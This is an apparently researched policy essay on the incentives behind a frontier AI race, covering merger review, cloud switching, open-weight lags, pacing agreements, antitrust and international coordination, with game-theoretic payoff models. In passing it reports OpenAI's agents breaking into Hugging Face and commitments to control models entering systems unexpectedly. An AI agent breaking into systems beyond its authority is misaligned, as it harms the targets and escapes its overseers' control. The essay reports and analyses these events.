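Merger review discourages a dominant supplier from buying companies that its competitors depend on. US officials can ask a court to block a merger that may substantially reduce competition, so the buyer has a reason to abandon a deal that might be blocked or to promise its rivals fair treatment. In 2022, Nvidia gave up its planned $40 billion purchase of the chip designer Arm after the Federal Trade Commission sued to stop it.

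The Justice Department is asking whether Nvidia's $12.93 billion purchase of Hugging Face would give Nvidia control of a fundamental distribution point for AI, according to NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. Nvidia says more than 18 million people use the site and have shared at least 3 million models there, as reported in UA.News' *US DOJ reviews Nvidia’s $12.9bn Hugging Face deal*. An owner that sells chips could favour models and software that run best on its own hardware. Nvidia says that Hugging Face will keep supporting other companies' chips and clouds, and expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027.

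Merger law has had less effect on minority stakes. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) decided in 2024 that neither Amazon's nor Google's investment in Anthropic qualified for a merger investigation. *Nvidia is Building a Shield of Concentrated Power* (Kirkwood, 2025) cites the CMA's count of more than 90 partnerships and investments involving the same six technology companies.

Competition authorities can also restrict exclusive deals, in which a supplier rewards customers for buying nothing from its rivals. Kirkwood reports that US officials have investigated whether Nvidia penalises buyers who use other companies' chips. Officials have also considered whether Nvidia offered larger allocations of AI chips to customers who bought its networking equipment, according to Tom's Hardware's *Dept of Justice reportedly probes Nvidia*. While chips are scarce, a developer may fear losing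 its place in the queue more than paying a higher price. A ban on such terms would let it divide its orders among several suppliers. The investigation began under President Biden and has not led to a lawsuit.

A developer with several chip and cloud suppliers would depend less on any one company that profits from rapid AI development. It would probably also get chips sooner and at lower prices, and so train models faster. Merger review and bans on exclusive deals do not give careful developers better terms than careless ones.

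### Switching between clouds

Access and switching rules make it easier for customers to leave a supplier. A developer that can move to another cloud can refuse its supplier's demands, so suppliers have to treat customers better to keep them.

The CMA found that UK businesses very rarely switch clouds. Providers charged "egress fees" for moving data out, and their systems differed so much that customers who switched had to rebuild software and retrain staff (Kirkwood, *UK Regulator Probes Microsoft While Backing Voluntary Cloud Rules*, 2026). In July 2025, its inquiry group recommended that the CMA consider giving AWS and Microsoft "strategic market status", which would have allowed it to impose binding rules on them. The CMA's board instead accepted voluntary commitments in March 2026. These include extending the standards of the EU's Data Act to British customers (Mondaq, *CMA Decision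 To Shelve Cloud Services SMS Investigations Raises Questions*, 2026).

*UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by October AWS and Microsoft had dropped their fees for customers who move to another provider and had begun linking their data centres to those of competitors, starting with Google's. The CMA still wants them to make it easier to manage logins across clouds and to move whole systems, and it will review progress again in spring 2027. The changes so far make it cheaper to leave, but they may not lead more customers to do so. The French cloud company OVHcloud told the CMA that technical differences were the biggest obstacle to switching, and those differences remain.

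The CMA has also proposed strategic market status for Microsoft's business software, partly to check whether customers can freely choose AI tools other than Microsoft's. The deadline for a final decision is February 13, 2027, according to the CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026).

Making it easier for customers to switch between AI models could slow a race between developers or speed it up. If a lead became harder to keep, developers would gain less from speed. But if customers moved quickly to the most capable model, and the only fast developer won 95 units of the prize instead of 80, its gain from speed would rise from 25 to 40. Rules that make switching easier would improve safety more reliably if customers also had trustworthy audits to compare.

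### Public computing facilities

Public computing facilities mainly affect researchers. A scientist who wants to test a large model usually needs computing power from a developer or a cloud company, and may hesitate to criticise that supplier. A public facility removes this dependence and can require researchers to publish their results in return for computing time.

Public computing facilities are small so far. Isambard-AI, a British public supercomputer that became fully operational in 2025, has 5,448 Nvidia chips and draws less than 10 megawatts. Anthropic's commitments alone cover more than 350 times as much power. Isambard-AI can support research on safeguards and tests of smaller models, but it cannot support a public frontier developer. A government that built a facility large enough to do so would either add another competitor to the race or, if it closed the private developers, centralise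 development.

### Duties to know the customer

Cloud companies have little reason to ask what their customers do, because a dangerous customer pays as much as a safe one. Know-your-customer duties give them a reason by penalising companies that don't find out. These duties are practical because few companies make advanced chips or rent them out in bulk, and they would be harder to enforce if the market were more dispersed.

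In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required cloud companies to verify their customers' identities and report transactions that could let a foreign customer train a large model useful for cyberattacks, according to Akin's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule* (2024). Such reports would give officials warning before a dangerous model existed.

The department's November 2026 rule has a narrower purpose. It extends US chip export controls, which had not generally covered remote access through the cloud (The Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026)). A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows that companies from China or certain other countries will get more than a set amount of computing power there. That amount is 12 million units on an official scale, or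 about 760 Nvidia H100 chips.

The rule makes it risky for a supplier not to ask data centres about their customers. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that if a data centre will not say enough about its customers, and the supplier cannot resolve the doubt, the law presumes that the supplier knew. Data centres that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence, so it is too early to judge the results. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) questions whether the department has the legal authority for the whole rule, since Congress has not passed a bill that would have granted it.

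The rule is poorly suited to improving safety because it depends on where a customer has its headquarters, not on how carefully the customer works. No identity check would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, because OpenAI was already well known. Officials can also notify individual companies in writing that they need a licence for particular customers or destinations. If officials used this power widely, who may develop AI would depend on their judgement rather than on published rules.

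### Open-weight models

Anyone with enough computing power can run a copy of an open-weight model, so these models spread access without action by a competition authority. They also weaken the market power of closed developers, which keep their models on their own or their partners' servers. Cloutier and colleagues judge that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, from the Chinese companies Z.ai and Moonshot, can do many of the coding tasks that drove Anthropic's revenue growth. Cheap substitutes reduce the profit from being slightly ahead. They may also make closed developers hurry, since a developer can charge little for a model that is no better than a free one.

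The open model GLM-5.2 helped Hugging Face defend itself when it was attacked in July, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. A critic in the same article replies that hospitals can't adapt as fast as criminals, who can change tactics in a week.

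Nobody can recall an open model once someone discovers that it has a dangerous ability. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users received the fixes.

Closed models are still ahead of open ones, so their developers have some control over when a new ability becomes widely available. Epoch AI, a research organisation, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) have estimated how long open models take to catch up.

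| Estimate | Abilities compared | Lag of the best open models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

AISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched a closed model from February on short hacking tasks and one from the previous November on longer ones. Its earlier tests had found a lag of 6 to 10 months. Epoch's figures do not show the same narrowing, but the two organisations use different tests. *How far behind are open models* argues that public benchmarks understate the lag by almost a factor of two, which would turn Epoch's estimate of four months for general ability into nearly eight.

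A leading developer might train a model with a dangerous new hacking ability and decide not to release it. If open developers keep up their recent pace, somebody will publish a comparable model after roughly half a year. Software companies could use that time to fix the flaws the withheld model had found. The delay might be longer if open developers rely on copying the answers of closed models, because they could not copy a model they had no access to. But the leader cannot keep the ability scarce for years just by withholding its own model.

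Extending the delay would require open-weight developers to hold back as well. The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary testing framework does not cover their models. Many of the strongest open-weight models come from China. Tests also have to take place before publication, on a version without safeguards, because users can remove safeguards, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

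## Promises and agreements among rival developers

If one developer withholds a dangerous model, another may publish a similar one within a few months. Restraint lasts longer if several developers hold back together. They can each promise to do so, or make a pacing agreement, which is a joint commitment by rivals to limit how fast they advance capabilities.

### Promises that a company makes alone

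From 2023 to February 2026, Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became too capable for its safeguards. Its revised policy no longer commits it to pause when it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. In the two-developer example, a developer that is careful while its rival is fast gets −5, when it could have got 20 by going fast too. The original promise exposed Anthropic to that kind of loss. The revised policy reduces this exposure because it mostly applies when Anthropic is far enough ahead to wait.

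Anthropic could change its policy because nobody outside the company had a right to enforce the old one. Officials can sometimes treat a false safety claim as consumer deception, and California's SB 53 makes large developers follow the safety frameworks they publish. But a developer can still amend its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It can also leave its more demanding promises out of the framework. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic wrote a separate framework to comply with SB 53.

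Companies sometimes pause training without a binding promise to do so. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face. On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, 2026). Anthropic is using the time to improve security, and has found more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems (Punto Informatico, *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*, in Italian). The leaders of both companies cited their own pauses on November 30 while asking for stricter rules (Grande, *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules*, 2026).

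These pauses are real sacrifices, but each company chose the length of its own and can decline to repeat it. Anthropic has also adopted a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones, and Amodei said the wait could grow (The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026)). The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors. Amodei suggested a wait of 60 to 90 days for a law that would bind every frontier developer. The gap is what one would expect if Anthropic were willing to wait much longer when its rivals have to wait too, though it may have just started with a modest figure.

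A promise can also influence competitors, an effect Amodei calls a "Race to the Top". He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them, and says those companies almost always become more interested in that practice.

Amodei's evidence is his own experience of recruitment. Mowshowitz likes the idea but notes that candidates who want a job at Anthropic have a reason to praise its practices. He also objects that Anthropic, by staying at the front, encourages others to race towards more powerful AI. Amodei accepts that being ahead speeds up the field. His mechanism is more believable for visible practices that take little effort, such as publishing test results, than for giving up months of progress.

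### Boards and trusts

Some developers have adopted corporate structures meant to make their promises harder to abandon. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation under Delaware law, so its directors must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose. Directors can therefore defend a costly pause in development, but the law rarely requires one. Members of the public whom an accident might harm cannot sue over how directors strike this balance, because only shareholders with a large enough holding can.

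Anthropic created a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees hold no financial stake in the company and can elect a majority of its board. They could replace directors who neglected safety, but they don't decide when to train a model. Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could change this arrangement without the trustees' consent.

At OpenAI, a nonprofit foundation appoints the directors of the business. When the company reorganised in 2025, it made commitments to the attorneys general of Delaware and California, including that directors would consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' profits, when deciding safety and security questions. This protection is stronger in one respect than a purely internal rule, because elected officials outside the company can object if it breaks the commitments.

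Legal authority over a company may have little effect if the people who run it can leave. In November 2023, the board of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Sam Altman. Nearly all of the company's staff threatened to move to Microsoft, its largest investor, and the board reinstated him within five days. This is only indirect evidence, because the dispute was not about a particular safety promise. But a board that ordered a long pause would need its staff to accept the order, and many of them would lose money from the pause.

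### Why rivals might keep an agreement

In a single round of the two-developer example, each developer always gets 25 more from going fast than from being careful, so neither would keep an unenforced agreement to be careful. Such an agreement can hold if the game is repeated. For example, the developers could play every year and agree to be careful until one goes fast, after which both would go fast for good.

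A developer that keeps the agreement gets 40 every round. One that breaks it gets 65 once, then 20 in every later round. Breaking the agreement therefore gains 25 now and loses 20 in each round afterwards. Let *δ* be the value today of receiving 1 in the next round. The later losses are worth 20 × (*δ* + *δ*² + *δ*³ + …), or 20 × *δ*/(1 − *δ*), and they outweigh the gain when

*δ* ≥ 25/45 ≈ 0.56.

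Restraint therefore holds if developers value next round's payoff at least 0.56 times as much as today's. Impatience and doubt that there will be a next round both lower *δ*. A company might value next year's money at 90 per cent of this year's but see a 40 per cent chance that the competition will be over by then. Its *δ* is then 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, which is below 0.56, so the company breaks the agreement.

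Restraint is harder to sustain when cheating takes longer to detect. If detection takes one more round, a developer that cheats gets the payoff of 65 twice before its rival responds. The condition for restraint becomes *δ*² ≥ 25/45, so *δ* must be at least about 0.75. This is why Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key to verifying a pacing agreement.

Ending cooperation for good is a harsh punishment, especially if an evaluator has mistaken a permitted training run for a breach. The developers could instead agree to punish a breach with a limited period of speed and then return to care. One round of punishment is too short, because it takes back at most 20 of the 25 that the cheating developer gained. Two rounds are enough if *δ* is at least about 0.72.

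Both versions have a serious flaw because developers punish a breach by going fast, and two fast developers do an average of 120 of harm to outsiders each round. A fine would punish the cheat without endangering anyone. It could also be smaller than the fine needed if the developers interacted for only one round. An expected penalty of 10 for each fast round would not make developers careful by itself, but it would lower the required *δ* from 0.56 to 0.33.

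### When a breach wins the race

The threat of future punishment works only if the rival will still be able to compete. Suppose that one round of speed gives a developer a probability *p* of getting so far ahead that its rival never catches up. The winner then keeps the whole prize of 100 and, having no one to race, spends 10 a round on care. In each later round, the cheat receives

90*p* + 20(1 − *p*) = 20 + 70*p*

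on average. If *p* is above two in seven, this is more than the 40 it would have received by keeping the agreement. It then gains from cheating both now and later, and no amount of patience makes it keep its word.

| Circumstances | Lowest *δ* at which the agreement holds |
|---|---|
| The rival discovers a breach after one round | 0.56 |
| After two rounds | 0.75 |
| After four rounds | 0.86 |
| After one round, but a breach has a 1 in 10 chance of winning for good | 0.66 |
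| After one round, with a 1 in 5 chance | 0.81 |
| After one round, with a 1 in 3 chance | None |
| After one round, with an expected penalty of 10 for each fast round | 0.33 |

Recursive self-improvement could make breaking an agreement much more valuable, because a developer with a slightly better AI could use it to extend its lead. Agreements would then be hardest to keep when the danger was greatest. Frequent checks would help, since a developer that can cheat undetected for only two weeks is less likely to win outright than one that can do so for a year. A limit on recursive self-improvement, such as Amodei's waiting period, addresses the problem more directly than a limit on product releases.

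### Amodei's three steps

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed three steps. Each frontier developer would first admit embedded evaluators. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Amodei did not think the steps had to happen strictly in that order.

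The second step is the pacing agreement. The law firm Holland & Knight explains that it could use capability checkpoints. For example, a model that could exploit software flaws at a certain success rate would have to pass specified alignment tests before development continued. Developers could also limit the computing power they use for training, the structure of their training runs, or their use of AI to improve AI.

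Support from other companies was less specific. Altman agreed that pacing was needed and promised to admit evaluators, while Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX and its AI business, wrote only "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the whole plan. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, did not endorse a joint slowdown. He argued that developers already have a strong incentive to fix their models, since nobody will buy a dangerous product. That incentive is much weaker when the product endangers people other than the buyer.

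By December Anthropic had partly carried out the first step. Six METR researchers have had access similar to an employee's since mid-October, according to Punto Informatico. Mowshowitz argues that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given evaluators all the access "employee-like" implies, because protecting trade secrets makes full access expensive and awkward. The companies had announced no joint limit on the pace of development, and the third step depends on governments.

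Amodei wrote in September that regulating all US frontier developers would be the most effective way to pace AI development, because it would cover those unwilling to cooperate. He wanted companies to set standards together in the meantime, because laws take time to pass (The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*).

### A standards body without a regulator

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for a mostly industry-funded organisation to test the most powerful models before release. OpenAI confirmed in September that it was working on the idea with Google and Anthropic, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). They have tentatively named it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

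*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the authority would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. The companies first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. They decided to go ahead without it and hoped to launch by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

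Their model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates US brokerage firms and is funded mainly by their fees and fines. It writes rules, inspects its members, and can fine or expel them. These powers are effective because US law requires almost every firm that trades securities for the public to join, so an expelled firm loses that business. They are also effective because the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, approves most of FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties.

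The AI companies' plan has neither feature so far. Stan reports that nobody has set out the authority's enforcement powers. If it can only expel members, a developer that faces a costly decision can leave first. Suppose a certificate brings a developer business worth 10, and the authority withdraws it after every breach it finds. In the two-developer example, a developer would still gain 15 from speed after losing the certificate. To deter a breach, the certificate would have to be worth more than 25, perhaps because insurers or government buyers insisted on it.

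Even with legal powers, a body like FINRA can miss serious misconduct. A review that FINRA commissioned in 2009 found that its examiners had missed opportunities to investigate the frauds of Allen Stanford and Bernard Madoff. The Standards Authority would also have far fewer members than FINRA, which oversees thousands of firms. If one of three founders provided a third of the budget, the Authority's staff might hesitate to fail that founder's model.

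### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence involves the government but gives it little power. The six signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. They met members of the administration's AI task force on December 3 and accepted dates for some of their commitments, which CNA (2026) lists:

| Date | What the companies have undertaken to do |
|---|---|
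| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a process for controls that stop models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

The Accord's deadlines make it easier to check, because anyone can ask in January whether a company has hired an auditor, but meeting them is little evidence that the auditor or the controls will be good. The companies also haven't agreed to slow training or releases. The Accord could support a future pacing agreement by putting people in each company who know what its models are doing, but those people would need permission to tell outsiders.

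Auditors may also be reluctant to upset a client that pays them well. Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years, according to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*.

### When a slowdown is a cartel

Competition law is an obstacle to stronger agreements. The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, including price-fixing and agreements between competitors whose only purpose is to restrict output, as illegal "per se", whatever their justification. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

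Holland & Knight contrast two ways of framing cooperation. A court may see an agreement between developers to slow capability development as a restriction of output. It is more likely to apply the rule of reason if they invest jointly in safety research and each decides its own timetable. Mondaq similarly distinguishes technical safety work from decisions about what to sell and when.

| Lower legal risk | Higher legal risk |
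|---|---|
| Warning each other about attacks and flaws in models | Exchanging release dates and training budgets |
| Developing tests together | Agreeing on a maximum amount of training |
| Sharing methods of defence | Agreeing that nobody will release a model before a certain date |

The agreements that would do most to slow a race carry the highest legal risk, and a good motive is no defence to a per se violation. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineers' association's ban on competitive bidding. The association had argued that cheap engineering could be dangerous, but the court held that the supposed danger of competition itself could not justify the ban.

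Developers might find a delay easier to defend legally if it were a side effect of another joint project. Under the doctrine of ancillary restraints, a restriction can be lawful if a legitimate collaboration reasonably needs it. For example, a joint safety test that takes a month to run might delay each model by a month. In an article by the French technology site Clubic, John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge suggests that the companies should have emphasised shared safety protocols and treated slower releases as a consequence. They made that argument harder by calling publicly for a coordinated slowdown. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, is more optimistic, arguing that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and that the doctrine protects them.

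Legal uncertainty discourages cooperation even when a court would eventually allow it. An antitrust investigation can last years, require millions of pages of documents and put executives under questioning.

### The European carmakers

A European case shows how technical cooperation can turn into collusion. Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group met regularly to discuss a system that removes nitrogen oxides from diesel exhaust by injecting a fluid called AdBlue. A bigger AdBlue tank lets a car clean its exhaust more thoroughly between refills. From 2009 to 2014, the companies coordinated the size of their tanks and assured each other that none would clean exhaust better than the law required, although they had the technology to do so.

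In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million, or about $1 billion. Daimler paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel. The Commission accepted some of the companies' cooperation, such as their common standard for the neck of the tank, which let drivers refill any car with the same nozzle.

The carmakers' agreement limited how clean each car would be, whereas a safety standard should set a minimum that companies remain free to exceed. An AI standards body could make the same mistake if its members agreed that one set of tests was enough and that nobody would embarrass the others by doing more. The body would then protect its members from competition over safety. In Clubic's article, Roger Alford, a former deputy head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, warns that an agreement not to deploy safety measures could count as collusion over quality.

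A pacing agreement also sets a ceiling, but on capability. The carmakers' ceiling left bystanders breathing dirtier air, whereas a ceiling on capability could protect bystanders while denying customers the better models they want. Competition authorities have good reason to condemn agreements like the carmakers', but that case gives them less guidance about pacing agreements.

### Exemption or guidance

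AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Koenig (2026) in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Some senators had already secured a narrower exemption in the annual defence policy bill earlier in the year, before further negotiations, as Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*. In mid-November antitrust experts were still debating whether Congress should grant any exemption.

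Enforcers were sceptical. Andrew Ferguson of the FTC said, "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," meaning it would protect established companies from newcomers. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought existing law had room for safety work and offered to meet any developer with a specific concern. Lina Khan, who led the FTC under President Biden, said existing laws already cover dangerous products. Jonathan Kanter, who led the antitrust division under Biden, said legitimate safety collaboration needs no exemption because antitrust law doesn't prohibit it.

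The Justice Department was considering new guidance instead. Mondaq suggests modelling it on a 2014 cybersecurity statement, in which officials said companies could share technical information about hackers without much antitrust risk. Most of the experts consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) preferred guidance to a formal exemption. One pointed out that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

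Antitrust guidance would make it easier for developers to share warnings and tests, but it cannot fully protect an agreement to slow development. Federal officials can promise not to sue, but customers, rivals and state attorneys general can sue anyway, and private plaintiffs who win antitrust cases collect three times their losses. Under a 1984 law, courts judge registered joint research projects by the rule of reason, and the damages those projects owe are limited, but the law does not cover a simple agreement to slow down.

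Opponents of an exemption think that established companies would use it to stay ahead. Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading US companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request "a ruse". There is some basis for this suspicion, because the leader keeps its lead if everybody slows by the same amount. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) notes that Anthropic was ahead when its chief executive, Amodei, called for a slowdown.

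The two-developer example contains the same ambiguity. Moving from speed to care raises each developer's payoff from 20 to 40, and in the example all of that gain comes from fewer accidents. A real agreement might also let developers charge more for older models, as a cartel would, and no one could tell from their profits alone how much of the gain came from safety.

But without legal protection, companies that want to slow down together may be unable to, even if everyone outside the industry would benefit. A narrow exemption from competition law could answer much of the cartel objection. It could cover only published terms, such as a waiting period before a new model helps to train the next one, and leave prices, customers and wages under the usual rules. Any developer could join on the same terms, and the exemption would expire unless Congress renewed it. Government officials would approve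 the terms in advance and attend the meetings.

US law has precedents for letting rivals cooperate under government supervision. In 1975 the Supreme Court held that stock exchanges could fix brokers' commissions without breaking antitrust law, because Congress had given the SEC power to supervise the rates. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the Federal Emergency Management Agency used the Defense Production Act to let medical suppliers coordinate, and companies that followed an approved plan gained a defence against antitrust suits. Supervision does not always protect customers, however, since investors paid inflated commissions for decades while the SEC oversaw the rates.

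A direct legal limit on the pace of development would avoid some of these problems. Companies would not need an exemption to obey it, and it would bind developers that refused to join an agreement. US competition law allows rivals to lobby for such a limit together. Anthropic circulated a draft AI safety bill in October, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The bill would let a judge suspend a model, but only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The waiting period that Amodei proposed in November would instead apply to every powerful new model.

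Until Congress passes such a law, a supervised agreement is the more realistic way to set a common pace. Its value would depend heavily on who supervises it. According to Clubic, Ferguson told a conference that President Trump would have the final say on any AI policy. Published criteria and court review would make it harder to use that power to favour one developer.

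## Incentives between states

An agreement among US developers would not bind their Chinese competitors, and a US law would reach them only through their business in the United States. Each government could restrain its own developers, but governments also worry about falling behind. Amodei's third step is for democratic and authoritarian governments to reach an understanding, which means giving each a reason to hold back.

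### Why no court can stop the race

A government can correct an externality at home with a fine or a court order, but nobody has that power over states. The International Court of Justice hears a dispute only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction. The UN Security Council can impose sanctions, but the United States and China can each veto them. States can also leave most treaties after giving notice.

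An agreement between states therefore has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each member does better by keeping it than by breaking it. States weigh the same gains and losses as companies in a pacing agreement, but no judge can fine a state for breaking the agreement, so other states have to supply the penalties and rewards.

Military rivalry makes restraint harder because a state that loses a race may fear for its independence, whereas a company loses money. Emery-Xu and colleagues quote Vladimir Putin's 2017 claim that whoever leads in AI "will be the ruler of the world". Racing also makes it harder to stop. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing encourages secrecy and hinders cooperation between the United States and China on safety research.

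### When a lead makes a race safer

In 2022 Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said that the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in some technologies. A long lead can give the leading state time to be careful, but it can also make the state that is behind desperate.

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), model two states that gradually learn how to build a powerful technology. The state that is behind may catch up, because progress depends partly on chance. At each stage a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. A more powerful version gives a state a better chance of winning, but it also raises the risk of a disaster, which would hurt its rival as well. Both states would rather lose the race than suffer the disaster. In this model, enmity is how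 bad it is for a state to lose.

A simplified version with invented figures shows how the laggard decides whether to wait or deploy. A disaster has a payoff of −100 for the laggard. It will lose if it waits. If it deploys now, it has a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster and some chance of winning; otherwise it loses.

| Cost of losing | Chance of winning by deploying now | Expected cost of waiting | Expected cost of deploying now | Choice |
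|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 30% | 60 | 46 | Deploy |
| 20 | 30% | 20 | 22 | Wait |
| 60 | 5% | 60 | 61 | Wait |

A lead is therefore safer when enmity is moderate or the laggard is too weak to win by gambling. When enmity is high and the laggard is capable, a close race can be safer, because a state that has caught up can compete with a version of the technology it understands better. Chinese developers' best open-weight models are only months behind the leading closed ones, so China looks more like a capable laggard than a weak one. If so, slowing it slightly could be more dangerous than leaving it alone. Fernández Domingos and Han found weak signs that people who fell behind in their online race gambled in the same way.

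Safety research can also backfire in this model. Suppose losing does the laggard 30 units of harm, and it has a 30 per cent chance of winning by deploying now. If deployment carries a 15 per cent risk of disaster, its expected harm is 31.5, which is more than 30, so the laggard waits. If a discovery cuts the risk of disaster to 12 per cent, the expected harm falls to 29.4 and the laggard deploys. The risk of disaster therefore rises from zero to 12 per cent, though further discoveries would reduce it again. Lower enmity never increases the risk in the model.

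### What states know about each other

In Armstrong's model, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues adapt it to two states and add luck. They call a race decisive if a small advantage nearly guarantees victory. States usually take more risks in a decisive race, because dropping a precaution improves their chance of winning more.

Openness about capabilities tends to be more dangerous than secrecy when a race is very decisive, as in Armstrong's model, but it is safer when luck matters more. In one simulation, the switch comes at the level of decisiveness where a state would win about 65 per cent of the time if its lead equalled a tenth of what it could gain by dropping all its precautions.

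Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States hurried to build its own intercontinental missiles. In 1961, when it had 40, it learned that the Soviet Union had 4. Proof of Soviet weakness might have prevented the race, but mistaken estimates cannot fully explain it, because the United States kept building after 1961 and had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965.

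In the model, the race becomes more dangerous if the loser's tests can also cause a disaster. Each state then gains less from being careful, since its rival may cause the disaster anyway. This version describes AI better than one in which only the winner's technology is dangerous, because developers can do harm while they are still testing.

### Certifying countries

States can use trade to penalise each other without a court. In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager and colleagues propose an international organisation that would certify countries instead of companies. Governments would agree on minimum standards for regulating civilian AI, and the organisation would check whether each country had enacted and was enforcing them. National regulators would still deal with the developers.

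Certified countries would ban imports of goods from uncertified countries if AI formed part of the supply chain, and could refuse to sell those countries specialised chips. The organisation could make these restrictions a condition of certification, so a country that continued this trade would risk losing its own certification.

Aviation provides a precedent for one state pressing another to meet safety standards. US officials assess whether other countries' aviation authorities meet international standards. In May 2021 they downgraded Mexico, whose airlines could then keep their existing flights to the United States but not add new ones. Mexico reformed its aviation law and regained its rating in September 2023. The penalty was narrow, and Mexico could end it by fixing known faults. Unlike better aircraft inspections, however, AI standards could require a country to give up a military advantage.

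Defining the banned trade would be difficult. A steel mill might use a chatbot to plan its maintenance, and a ban that covered its steel would eventually cover nearly everything. A ban on AI services alone would be easier to enforce but would cost an outsider less. The proposal also leaves out military AI, where states have the strongest reasons to race.

### Access to the European market

The European Union already uses access to its market as leverage, although it assesses models rather than countries. Its AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Providers of the most capable models must assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

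Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these rules. It can demand documents, evaluate models, and require providers to restrict, withdraw or recall them. It can also fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $65 billion, the maximum fine is $1.95 billion, compared with $1 million per violation under California's SB 53.

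A developer that makes one model for the whole world may test it to European standards, which would also protect people outside Europe. But it can also withhold the model from the EU. In 2024 Meta said it would do this with a new model that handled images as well as text, because of regulatory uncertainty. The Commission's leverage over a company therefore depends on how much the European market is worth to that company. The Commission also has little leverage over models that a developer uses only internally.

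Foreign governments can retaliate on a company's behalf. In August 2025 President Trump threatened countries with tariffs and limits on chip exports if their digital taxes or rules discriminated against US companies. A fine that would deter a developer might therefore cost Europe more than it cost the developer.

### A club of states

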